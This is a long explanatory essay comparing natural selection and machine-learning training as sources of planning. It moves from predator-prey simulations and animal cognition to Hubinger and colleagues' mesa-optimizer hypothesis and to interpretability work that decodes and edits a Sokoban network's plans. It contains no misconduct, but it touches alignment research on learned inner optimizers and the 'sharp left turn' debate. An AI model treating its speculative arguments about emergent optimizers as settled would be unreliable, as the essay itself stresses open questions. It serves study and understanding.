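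Mugan and MacIver collected the routes by which the best planner had survived and let the habitual prey choose among them. If the habitual prey could see the predator at the start, it considered only routes that had worked against a predator in that position. It became more likely to choose routes that had served it well, but once it set off, it followed its route to the end, whatever the predator did. The habitual and planning prey therefore started with equally good knowledge, so any difference in survival would come from how they used it.

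### Open water

Mugan and MacIver first left the grid empty, like open water, and let the prey see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from planning. In an earlier version of the simulation, described in *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning* (Mugan and MacIver, 2018), prey that did no planning never survived in the open, and planning hardly helped those with the shortest sight because they usually saw the predator too late.

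However, the habitual prey survived about as often as the best planner at every range of vision. The planner kept finding the same solution of moving away from the predator to an edge of the grid and following that edge to safety. Rodents similarly often keep to the walls of an open space. An animal with that habit doesn't need to work out the route again.

The planner had to find these routes before the habitual prey could use them. Real animals that couldn't plan would have to get their habits through trial and error, in their own lives or their ancestors', and many would die in the process.

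### Adding places to hide

The researchers then let the prey see across the whole grid but added obstacles that blocked both its view and its movement. They created 200 arrangements of obstacles, 20 at each of ten levels of clutter.

| Clutter | Average number of obstacles, out of 225 cells | Routes by which planners survived | Survival of planners compared with habitual prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13 | Much alike | No significant difference |
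| Middling | 20 to 35 | Varied | Significantly higher |
| High | 45 to 75 | Much alike | No significant difference |

Planners also survived most often at moderate levels of clutter, though even there most of them died. Mugan and MacIver plot average survival in cluttered surroundings on an axis that ends at 45%, and survival in open water on one that ends at 10%.

In partly cluttered surroundings, the best move depends on where the predator is, and a good move can change what the predator sees. Suppose two gaps lead past a thicket and the predator is equally likely to be near either. A prey animal that always takes the left gap runs into the predator half the time, while one that looks first can take the gap the predator isn't near. In denser vegetation there may be only one gap, so both prey animals have to take it. On open ground, a faster predator can cut off either path, so the choice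 makes little difference.

Besides choosing the clearer path, the planners used obstacles to evade the predator. Some hid behind one, moving back and forth to stay out of sight. Others drew the predator round one side and escaped round the other. The habitual prey might repeat the same movements, but those movements would work only if the predator happened to move as it had before.

These tactics also required good eyesight. In the surroundings with the most varied escape routes, when Mugan and MacIver limited the planners' view to one, three or five cells, the planners no longer hid and did no better than habitual prey that could see the whole grid. They often lost sight of the predator and had to plan for all the places it might be, which led to fatal mistakes.

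### Was it a fair contest?

The habitual prey was an unusually weak comparison for the planning prey because it couldn't react to the predator once it had set off. Real habits are often more flexible. A frog's response depends on what is in front of it, and the model-free hen could have stored a different value for each path at every fork. In the two-gap example, a reflex to take the gap further from the predator would be enough.

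A model-free prey could store a value for each of its moves in every combination of its own position and the predator's. An empty grid has 225 × 225 = 50,625 combinations, each with up to four moves to evaluate, and many of the values would be wrong as soon as the obstacles changed. A prey that had to learn them by getting caught would not live long enough. So although this prey could react to the predator, it would probably do badly too, because it would have too much to learn.

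An inherited rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator" would be harder for planning to beat. It would apply to any arrangement of obstacles and wouldn't require the animal to foresee anything. Mugan and MacIver didn't test such a rule, so their results show that planning beats following a memorised route, but not that it beats every simpler way of using cover.

The simulation is also limited evidence about fatal mistakes, because the habitual prey didn't risk its life to acquire its routes and began another trial after each death with its memory intact. Planning was useful in the simulation because the best route kept changing. Mugan and MacIver expect that a planning predator would use obstacles in similar ways, although a predator that fails usually loses only a meal. Danger is a separate reason to plan. In *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition*, MacIver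 and Finlay describe planning as learning from hypothetical experience, and they expect it to be especially valuable when an outcome is irreversible. Death is the extreme case, but the same reasoning applies to any move that can't be undone, such as pushing a box into a corner in the puzzle game Sokoban.

### From water to land

Mugan and MacIver connect their results to the first vertebrates that came onto land, around 380 million years ago. Light travels much further through air than through water. They calculate that an eye 10 millimetres across can see a black disc 30 centimetres wide from about 7 metres away in coastal water and 480 metres away in daylight on land. In much of the water where animals live, a fish may see a predator only when it is about a body length away, which leaves roughly a second to respond. Fish and amphibians have a pair of giant nerve cells, called Mauthner cells,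 that trigger a very quick escape, but other land vertebrates have lost them.

Fossils suggest that vertebrates began to look through air before they lived fully on land. MacIver and Finlay report that vertebrates' eye sockets tripled in size and moved to the top of the skull during the transition to land. Tripling the width of a 10-millimetre eye increases how far it can see in coastal water only from 7.2 to 7.7 metres, but more than doubles how far it can see through air.

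Land has trees, bushes and hills as well as longer views, and the empty grid showed that longer views alone don't make planning worthwhile. Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with real habitats by measuring how unevenly gaps are spread across a landscape. Open water has too little cover for planning to help much, and coral reefs and salt marshes have too much. The grids on which planning worked best resembled savannas, where open ground separates clumps of trees. They also resembled parts of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, which researchers consider similar to the places where early hominids lived. The comparison assumes that animals can see across the gaps, but a lizard in tall grass may not be able to.

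Reptiles are a problem for this explanation. Many live on land and see well, but there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that they may lack the computing power to do so. Among animals heavier than a kilogram, mammals and birds have brains that are, relative to body size, 10 to 40 times as large as those of cold-blooded animals, and warmth makes nerve cells work faster. But jumping spiders have tiny brains and still show signs of planning when they stalk other spiders. Their eyesight is exceptionally sharp for their size, which fits the idea that vision matters. However, their prey mostly sit still in webs, so the spiders don't need to replan at every step.

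The timing doesn't suggest a sudden change either. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* describes an early forebrain that mainly strengthened older circuits for approach and avoidance, for example when a hungry animal had food in front of it. The paper says this arrangement seems to have persisted after vertebrates moved onto land. The first mammals appeared well over 100 million years after that move. Mugan and MacIver themselves think planning probably began with targets that stay put, such as an insect nest that an animal finds by smell. An animal could plan a route to the nest a few times and then follow it out of habit. Patchy landscapes and long-range vision might later have favoured animals that could use the same ability against something that moved.

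### Costly errors in the search for food

The neuroscientists Richard Passingham and Steven Wise also explain new mental abilities by the need to avoid mistakes, but they place the change much later and think the important mistakes were in foraging. In *The Neurobiology of the Prefrontal Cortex* (2012), they propose that new areas at the front of the brain evolved in the ancestors of today's monkeys and apes because these areas reduced such mistakes. Fruit ripens at different times in scattered trees, and an animal that travels to the wrong tree wastes energy and may meet a predator on the way. Older parts of the brain could gradually learn which places were worth visiting, but Passingham and Wise think the new areas let an animal choose a goal based on a single event.

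Their evidence comes partly from comparing brains, since monkeys and apes have prefrontal areas that seem to have no counterpart in rats. It also comes from monkeys with prefrontal damage. With enough practice, these monkeys can still learn which response to make to a picture, but they lose much of their ability to learn it quickly. They also stop using strategies that healthy monkeys use to avoid errors, such as changing their response when the picture changes.

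These experiments support the claim that the prefrontal cortex reduces errors now. They can't establish that it evolved for that reason, because faster learning would also help a monkey keep track of its companions. Learning from a single event also doesn't require means-end reasoning. A monkey that finds a tree bare and never returns has learned quickly, but it didn't have to combine a goal with general causal information to do so. The hypothesis comes closer to describing means-end reasoning when a monkey uses what it saw at one tree to choose between others it hasn't visited that season.

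### The cost of looking ahead

Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind make the opposing case in *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023). They argue that possible action sequences multiply so fast that an animal will often do better to learn than to think. With ten possible actions, there are 100 sequences of two actions and 100,000 sequences of five. Few of them are useful, and searching through them takes time and brain tissue. An animal also has to learn what its actions lead to before it can search. Enquist and his colleagues therefore expect most animals to rely on associative learning, including the chaining that let animals in their earlier simulations build up whole sequences without planning.

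Mugan and MacIver's planner has four possible moves at each step, so looking N steps ahead means considering up to 4^N sequences. That is 4,096 for six steps and about 268 million for the 14 steps to safety. Even with 5,000 simulated states, the planner could look only about six moves ahead if it considered every option. Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) reports that the simulations would have taken a single PC 35 years. Mugan and MacIver accept that no animal could plan in exactly this way.

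Learning can be far less demanding. Suppose getting a meal takes six steps, and only one of four possible actions is right at each step. An animal that can practise the steps from last to first needs an average of 2.5 tries to learn each one, or 15 in total, and never has to consider the 4,096 possible sequences.

But this works only if the animal survives its mistakes. If each wrong try had a 20% chance of killing it, only about 16% of animals would live to learn all six steps. Practice also has to stay useful. An animal that cracks the same kind of nut for years can learn the sequence once, but prey can't rehearse an escape when the arrangement of cover and the predator are different each time. Enquist and his colleagues have the stronger case for nut-cracking, and Mugan and MacIver for escaping predators, provided that looking a few steps ahead is enough.

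Animals can also reduce the number of sequences they have to consider. If an animal facing the six-step problem can recognise a useful halfway point, it can plan the first three steps and then the last three. That requires considering 64 + 64 = 128 sequences instead of 4,096. But the animal has to know which halfway points are useful, which it may have to learn by trial and error.

Another solution is to plan only when it matters. *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019) tested a prey that followed habits in enclosed parts of the grid and switched to planning when it was about to enter a more open area, where it could go in many directions. It followed habits 75% to 85% of the time, yet its survival rate was only 9% lower than that of a prey that planned at every step.

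Rats may do something similar. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain area involved in remembering places, sometimes fire as if the rat were already further along one of the paths. Many researchers interpret this as the rat imagining where each path leads. Like the rats that combined separate lessons about a chain and a drink, these rats were in a laboratory, where a mistake meant only a missed reward.

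Northwestern Engineering reports that in 2020 MacIver and the neurobiologist Dan Dombeck were starting experiments with small animals in a rearrangeable arena, with a robot as part of the surroundings. Such an arena could help distinguish planning from an inherited rule about staying behind cover. The experimenters could give an animal two hiding places that were equally close and equally well hidden from a pursuer, only one with a back exit. If the animal knew the layout but had never fled there before, a rule about cover would lead it to choose the dead end about half the time, while an animal that looked a few steps ahead would choose the hiding place with the exit.

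## Which training conditions match the selective ones

Mugan and MacIver's prey that acted from habit died repeatedly, but it kept its memory each time and began another trial. Neural networks learn from failure in much the same way, so it is hard to say what would count as a fatal mistake for one. The other conditions that favour means-end reasoning are easier to match with features of training.

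Training by reward usually proceeds in episodes, each of which is one run at a task, such as a single maze or game.

| Condition in nature | Nearest feature of a training regime | Effect on stored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Novel options | Episodes bring tasks the network hasn't met | The network has no stored answer |
| Varied goals | The goal changes between episodes | One response for each place isn't enough |
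| Harmful trial and error | The network gets few attempts in an episode, or can't undo its moves | It can't find the answer by failing repeatedly |
| Cheap computation | The network has enough size and computing steps to work out an answer | Stored responses lose some of their advantage |

Researchers can vary environments and goals separately. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, points out that one maze can host several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. Switching between these tasks changes the goal within the same maze. If researchers instead build new mazes but keep the task the same, a network that only ever has to find the exit may do well in thousands of them without representing the exit as one possible goal among others.

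### New tasks and changing goals

More varied training helps networks with new tasks. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that trained on one set of tasks and then moved to another. Agents whose first set contained more layouts or arrangements of objects started the second set closer to the performance they had reached on the first. They also predicted reward more accurately at the start of the second set. A model-free learner could do this if its stored values carried over to similar situations, so the result doesn't show that the agents worked out the consequences of their actions.

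Varied goals support a stronger conclusion. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings, in the sense that the model can be recovered from its choices.

To see how, suppose an agent can succeed either by opening a sticky door on more than k of its next ten tries, or by opening it on k or fewer, and has to commit to one of these in advance. If the door opens 70% of the time, the agent should choose "more than k" up to k = 6 and "k or fewer" from k = 7. The point at which it switches therefore reveals roughly how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues showed that the error in such an estimate is at most:

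√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If p is ½ and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 101 and 0.05 when n is 401. But if an agent only has to achieve immediate results, its choices need not reveal any of these probabilities.

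*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

The proof concerns what an agent's choices reveal, not how the agent stores the information. One could infer the same probabilities from a vast table that listed the right action for every goal, although each entry would be only a disposition to act. Richens and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that agents use their models to plan.

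They also suggest that animals that had to achieve such goals at the first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill them, would need an accurate model even if they lived alone in simple surroundings. Selection would not necessarily produce such animals, though, because it might favour a safe response that requires no model.

### Learning not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied when training produces a fixed response rather than an ability to learn. Their network's weights change slowly over many episodes but stay fixed within each one. The network can still learn during an episode because it receives its last action and reward as input and has a memory that carries information between steps. The weights correspond to what an animal inherits, and the episode to its lifetime.

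The task was a two-armed bandit, like Robson's. One arm always gave a reward of 0. The other arm's mean reward, μ, was drawn each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Individual rewards varied around μ with standard deviation σl. The uncertain arm was therefore usually worse, but the network could discover the exceptions only by trying it.

If the network tries the uncertain arm n times in a lifetime of T pulls, and then keeps to whichever arm seems better, its expected total is:

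−n + expected value of [(T − n) × μ × probability that the uncertain arm seems better]

Each trial loses 1 on average, and any benefit comes from the remaining pulls. Suppose first that a single pull reveals μ exactly. The formula then gives the shortest lifetime in which one trial is worthwhile.

| Variation between episodes (σp) | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Average gain on each later pull | Shortest lifetime in which a trial pays |
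|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 4 pulls |

Noise makes learning less worthwhile. With σp = 1 and a lifetime of 100 pulls, two trials of the uncertain arm are best if the noise, σl, is 1. If σl is 5, a network does best by never trying that arm. The arm is still better in 16% of lifetimes, but recognising this would take too long to make up for the reward lost in the trials.

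Lange and Sprekeler trained networks on many combinations of σp and σl, then tested them on bandits whose uncertain arm was always worse, so that every pull of it counted as exploration. Much as the theory predicted, some networks explored and then settled on an arm, while the rest always chose the safe arm. For a given lifetime, the switch from one strategy to the other depended on the ratio of σl to σp, and longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile in a wider range of conditions.

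The switch was also abrupt. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights at a setting near the boundary, where learning was slightly better in theory. Some networks learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm, so chance differences at the start of training could determine whether a network learned during its lifetime. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

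A second task used a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The small reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the large one in any of eleven. After collecting a reward, the network returned to its starting corner. Networks with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward, those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium one, and those with the longest lifetimes searched for the large one.

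Once a network had found the large reward, it took a shorter route there than it had taken while exploring. When too little time remained to reach it, the network went to the small reward instead. Lange and Sprekeler call these hallmarks of model-based behaviour. But the large reward could be in only eleven places and training lasted a million episodes, so the weights could have stored a direct route to each. The network also received a signal of how much time had passed, and could have learned a rule for when to give up on the large reward.

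When trial and error is too harmful to allow many attempts, training favours planning only if the network can get the information it needs in some other way, such as from earlier tasks or safer actions. In the bandit task, the network could find out how good the uncertain arm was in that lifetime only by pulling it, so when experimenting was too harmful, it learned a fixed response. The animal crossing a dangerous valley benefited from planning because it already had a model that ruled out most of the wrong routes.

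### When time spent planning is worth it

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, gave a network a quick way and a slow way to choose actions. The quick way was a set of reactive networks that had learned to imitate a planner on half of the tasks, and the slow way was the planner itself, which had a perfect model. A separate network learned when to use each. Every action took one unit of time, and planning took half a unit for each step in the plan, so a ten-step plan took 5 units to make and 10 to carry out.

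One task was a simplified version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with irreversible moves. The network that could choose between reacting and planning used 24 units of time on average, compared with 133 for one that always reacted and 45 for the best of those that always planned.

Labiosa and Hanna then changed the conditions across all five of their tasks. The network planned less when planning took longer and when more of the tasks were familiar, and it stopped planning when all of them were. It also planned less when they added a little randomness to the results of its actions, with its share of reactive choices rising from about 45% to 70%, mainly because it gave up long plans, which an unexpected result could spoil.

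In another experiment, with three of the tasks, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's actions. They eventually became good enough that the network stopped using the planner, so planning was useful only while the tasks were new.

### When would training produce a planner?

Labiosa and Hanna built the planner themselves. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked when training alone would produce a network that searches for ways to meet an objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. They offered theoretical reasons rather than examples, and expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

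The condition they discussed at greatest length is diversity. In their model, training has a total of P units of effort to spend. It uses f(x) of them to give the network the ability to do x units of searching in each situation. It divides the rest among N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. The best amount of search is the x that maximises:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and x units of search require x² units of training.

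| Situations (N) | Effort per situation without search | Best amount of search | Effort per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search hardly matters with ten situations, but with a thousand it increases the effort available in each one tenfold. Search does well in the model partly because each response is assumed to work in at most one situation. A rule such as keeping an obstacle between yourself and a predator works in many situations, so real surroundings can be very diverse without requiring much search.

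Hubinger and colleagues proposed several other influences:

| Feature of training | Expected effect on search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards short programs | Favours it | A method for solving any maze can be shorter than directions through one long maze |
| Tasks that involve predicting people | Favours it | People search for ways to reach goals, and a network that models this could reuse the machinery |
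| Large capacity, and memory between steps | Favours it | The network can represent a search and store intermediate results |
| A penalty on computing time | Opposes it | Stored answers are quicker |
| Search that programmers have built in | Opposes it | The network has less need to search for itself |

Limits on size and time can therefore have opposite effects. A network too small to store 1,000 routes might learn a general method for finding them, if it has enough room to represent the method and enough steps to use it.

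They also required that search be reachable, meaning that training can arrive at it through small changes that mostly improve performance. Papineau sets a similar condition for evolution, and it may be just as hard to meet in training, because a partial search procedure may be useless.

This was a hypothesis in 2019, and later work supports parts of it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that training had produced planning in a Sokoban-playing network with no built-in planner. Labiosa and Hanna's results fit the prediction about computing time, although they concern the use of a planner, not its origin. On network size, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that small networks either memorised the processes that generated their training data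 or learned a method that generalised. One of the transitions between strategies depended on a limit to what the network could represent, but the general method predicted sequences and did not search for actions.

The evidence on diversity is harder to interpret, because networks can handle new tasks without searching. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends training language-model agents on environments that contain more information and need longer plans, such as Sokoban, because agents trained this way keep more of their ability in other fields. But it notes that these agents rely on strong prior knowledge instead of conventional search.

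Hanna and Corrado (2025) made the problem of reachability more precise in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They define thinking as an action that earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world, but changes what the agent does next. They prove that the best possible agent in their model never thinks, because it already knows what to do and thinking delays the reward.

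A less capable agent can benefit from thinking. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. If the agent's present routine is worth 0.5, and one step of thought would switch it to a routine worth 0.8, thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so reward will strengthen it. But if both routines are worth 0.5, thinking is worth only 0.45, and training discourages it. Reward can therefore teach an agent to think only if thinking leads it to a better routine that it already has.

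### Where training differs from natural selection

An animal that takes the wrong path and dies has no more offspring, but a network that makes the same mistake loses the reward for the rest of the episode, and the training program then uses the failure to adjust its weights. If the same tasks keep returning, the network can memorize them through mistakes that would have killed thousands of animals.

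The difference is smaller if we compare the network to a lineage, as Lange and Sprekeler do, because a lineage can also survive the deaths of its members. A fatal mistake then corresponds to a move that ruins an episode. But a lineage can lose only a limited number of members, whereas a network can fail as many times as the computing budget allows. Irreversible moves therefore match danger well only when the tasks keep changing, so that the network can't rely on answers it learned from earlier failures.

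Natural selection also needs a population of variants. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, instead calculates how a small change in each weight would affect performance and adjusts all the weights together. It can improve thousands of separate responses without needing a chance mutation for each one.

Evolution builds brains through DNA, which specifies their structure only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it favours compact, general methods over long lists of responses. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so a large network can store long lists of responses. This difference weakens Schulz's and Robson's efficiency arguments for networks, although Hubinger and colleagues expect most training methods to have some bias towards simple solutions.

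### Learning from text before any reward

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text written mostly by people. The text describes what people do, what they want and what happens as a result. A model can learn from it that coconuts burst in a fire, even though the model has never handled a coconut or been rewarded for opening one. This is a form of learning by observation, which Papineau considered a crucial step towards means-end reasoning.

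Pretraining gives a model advantages that the quail lacked. The quail copied a demonstrator only when hungry, whereas a model learns about the results of actions that serve no goal of its own. A model also often acts by producing text, as the people it learned from did, so it doesn't have to match what it observes to its own movements. It has read people's plans as well as descriptions of their actions, so it may learn ways of reasoning along with the facts.

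A small experiment by Hanna and Corrado shows how this can help later learning. A network first learned to imitate an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid. The agent sometimes produced the signal A and headed for the bottom right corner, and sometimes produced B and headed for the top left. The signals had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado then gave the network a new task, rewarding it for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left.

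Networks without the pretraining never learned the task, because they never came across the reward. Pretrained networks did learn it, much faster if they could still produce the signals. One of these networks produced signal A, went to the bottom right, then produced signal B and went to the top left. It had combined two old routines for a new purpose, but it found the combination through rewarded trial and error. To meet Papineau's definition of means-end reasoning, it would have had to work out in advance that the combination would succeed.

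Hanna and Corrado also asked language models to add five four-digit numbers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly about 5% of the time when it had to continue straight from the question, and 96% of the time when the prompt included the partial sums. All eleven models they tested improved. This suggests that the models already had abilities that suitable intermediate steps could bring out. But the experimenters supplied the correct steps, and using supplied steps is easier for a model than finding them itself.

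When a pretrained model plans well, its training tasks may have produced the ability or only strengthened something the model learned from human text. Networks that learn from reward alone provide a better test of the four conditions, even though they are much less capable.

### How much does evolution predict about networks?

Quintin Pope thinks comparisons with evolution tell us little about how AI will develop. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), he criticises the argument that AI abilities will leap ahead once training produces a faster process of improvement inside the network, as human abilities did once evolution produced human learning. He points out that each generation of animals learns a great deal, but this learning is lost when they die, leaving only slight changes in the balance of inherited traits. In his view, the human leap had causes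 specific to evolution, so it is no evidence that AI will make one too.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases, since any two cases differ in their details. Pope replies, in the discussion of that response, that two cases can look alike but have completely different causes, in which case the outcome of one is no evidence about the other.

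Pope is right that resemblance isn't enough, but particular causes may still be shared. A better reply to the sceptic is to test a specific prediction from evolutionary theory on networks. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) did this in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, using a prediction about flexibility. Theory predicts that flexible traits will evolve when surroundings change and reliable cues are available, and that fixed traits will evolve when surroundings are stable. Water fleas, for example, save energy by growing a protective helmet only when they detect chemicals from predators.

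A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can likewise use examples in its prompt or rely on what training stored in its weights. In one of Ku and colleagues' tasks, the network had to label a handwritten character as 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labelled characters, one of which matched the character to be labelled. The researchers varied how often the correct labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were right. They then tested the networks with prompts that contradicted the labels that were currently correct.

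The results mostly followed the prediction. Networks relied on the prompt when the labels kept changing and the prompt was reliable, and relied more on their weights when the labels were stable. A second task, predicting points on a wave, gave a similar pattern.

In one clear exception, the networks kept using the prompt when the labels never changed and the prompt was always right. Theory predicts that animals will lose a flexible trait in such conditions, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that a network may lose almost nothing by keeping its flexibility, or that memorising labels for all 1,623 kinds of character may be too hard. In a related experiment with nearly stable labels, cutting the number of kinds to 100 made the networks rely on their weights instead of the prompt early in training.

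Ku and colleagues don't claim that training and evolution share a mechanism, and the comparison can work without one. Both processes favour strategies that perform well, so an argument about which strategy performs better can apply to both. For the same reason, a sceptic could fairly say that nobody needs biology to predict that a network will use its most reliable source of information. An argument about how much energy a brain needs, however, may not apply to training. If a network can get full reward either by planning or by storing every route, the energy that planning would take in an animal gives us no reason to expect one solution over the other, unless training also penalises extra computation.

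## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The version researchers mostly use has four boxes and four targets on a floor of eight by eight squares. A program generates the levels, so a network keeps getting new ones.

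Sokoban has novel tasks and harmful mistakes, two of the training conditions that favour planning. But the goal is the same in every level, so the game is a useful test of whether planning can arise without varied goals.

### A network that behaved as if it planned

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used only reward to train a network to play Sokoban. The network had a memory laid out as a grid, like the board, and could pass information through its layers several times before each move. The researchers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching through moves.

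After a billion moves of training, the best network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Another network, with built-in machinery for simulating moves, solved 84%. The best network can't have simply memorised its training levels, since the test levels were different. Storing the training solutions would also have been difficult, because the 900,000 levels typically took about 30 moves each, or about 27 million moves in total, and a network of this design has about 1.3 million weights.

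Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from fairly little data, and doing better with more time to compute. The network showed all three, but a large collection of good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. A more standard type of network, for example, solved 96% of the test levels.

### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examined the inner workings of a Sokoban-playing network that has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. In it, Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

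Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from those numbers what would happen on the square later in the level. One kind predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever did. The other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The simplest probes had only 160 weights, too few to solve a level themselves, so the network must have done most of the computation behind their predictions.

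These probes did far better than probes that looked at the board instead of the network's activations. The board probes were fairly easy to beat, because they saw only one square or a three-by-three patch, which seldom reveals where a box will go. Still, the result means that the network had brought information from the rest of the board to each square.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network began with a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route wouldn't work. In another, it switched a box to a different target.

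The plans also improved when the network had more time to compute. The researchers made it wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, and the arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately over those passes. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

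### Changing the plan

Accurate probes aren't enough to show that the network plans, because a habit can be as predictable as a plan. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the numbers that the probes read and watched what the network did.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern that a probe decoded as "never" to the squares of the short route, and marked only the first step of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained probes.

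| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, with untrained probes | Box takes the long route | Same, with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with untrained probes varied a lot, but the trained probes clearly did better. The researchers marked only the first step of the long route. The network filled in the rest, and the arrows showed a new plan along that route.

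The researchers had designed these simple levels for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits in difficult standard levels. Their probe for boxes could predict pushes 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the box plans it detected changed the network's next action as intended 49% of the time, or 82% counting any change of direction that didn't immediately ruin the level. Editing the player's planned direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the looser standard.

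So the plan for the boxes matters most. This makes sense because once the network has settled where a box should go, the player has little choice about where to stand. The network also often returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped interfering, which a list of stored moves wouldn't explain.

### Walking in circles to think

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes walked the player in a small circle, back to where it started, without touching a box. This looks wasteful, since the network loses 0.1 points for every move. It gains 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

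The circles gave the network time to plan. Most began within the first five moves, and they began when the plan was worse than usual. While the player circled, the plan grew by about 2.0 squares per move, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other levels. When the researchers made the network wait six moves at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

Waiting for six moves raised the success rate by 4.7%. If this means percentage points, waiting adds about 0.47 points per level in finishing bonuses, while the six moves subtract 0.6. This rough estimate leaves out the points for individual boxes and the moves wasted in a level that can't be finished. But it suggests why a network might do best to wait only when its plan is poor, which is roughly what this one learned to do.

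### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number per square, and 59 of them store parts of the plan. In one grid, for example, a high number on a square means that if a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

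To check this, they repeatedly erased what those 59 grids had carried over from the previous move, which reduced the success rate by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by only 10%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan grids reduced it by 41%.

The network builds a route in steps:

1. It marks possible pushes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each route by a square at a time. If the player will push a box right from one square, the box will arrive at the next square to the right, so the network marks a push there too. It extends routes backwards from the targets in the same way.
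3. Where a route meets a wall, the network puts a negative number. This spreads back along the route and cancels it, which leaves room for another.
4. Where two routes for immediate use conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The second step uses general causal information. The network's weights encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the network applies that fact on every square of every level. The researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40-square level, far larger than any in its training, by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

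It is less clear whether the network searches, meaning that it compares whole plans and chooses the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the numbers along a route also work somewhat like a value, since they determine which route the network selects. They therefore called the network a mesa-optimizer, the type of system that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted in 2019.

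In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) later tested AI systems as researchers by giving teams of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asking whether it formed plans. The agents could not see Bush and colleagues' paper or search the web. On average, the teams recovered 8.3 of 11 findings. They were good at finding what the network represents but worse at explaining how it builds plans, and they missed that it works from both ends. These results give some support to the original findings, though the paper may have been in the models' training text.

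### What the network has instead of a goal

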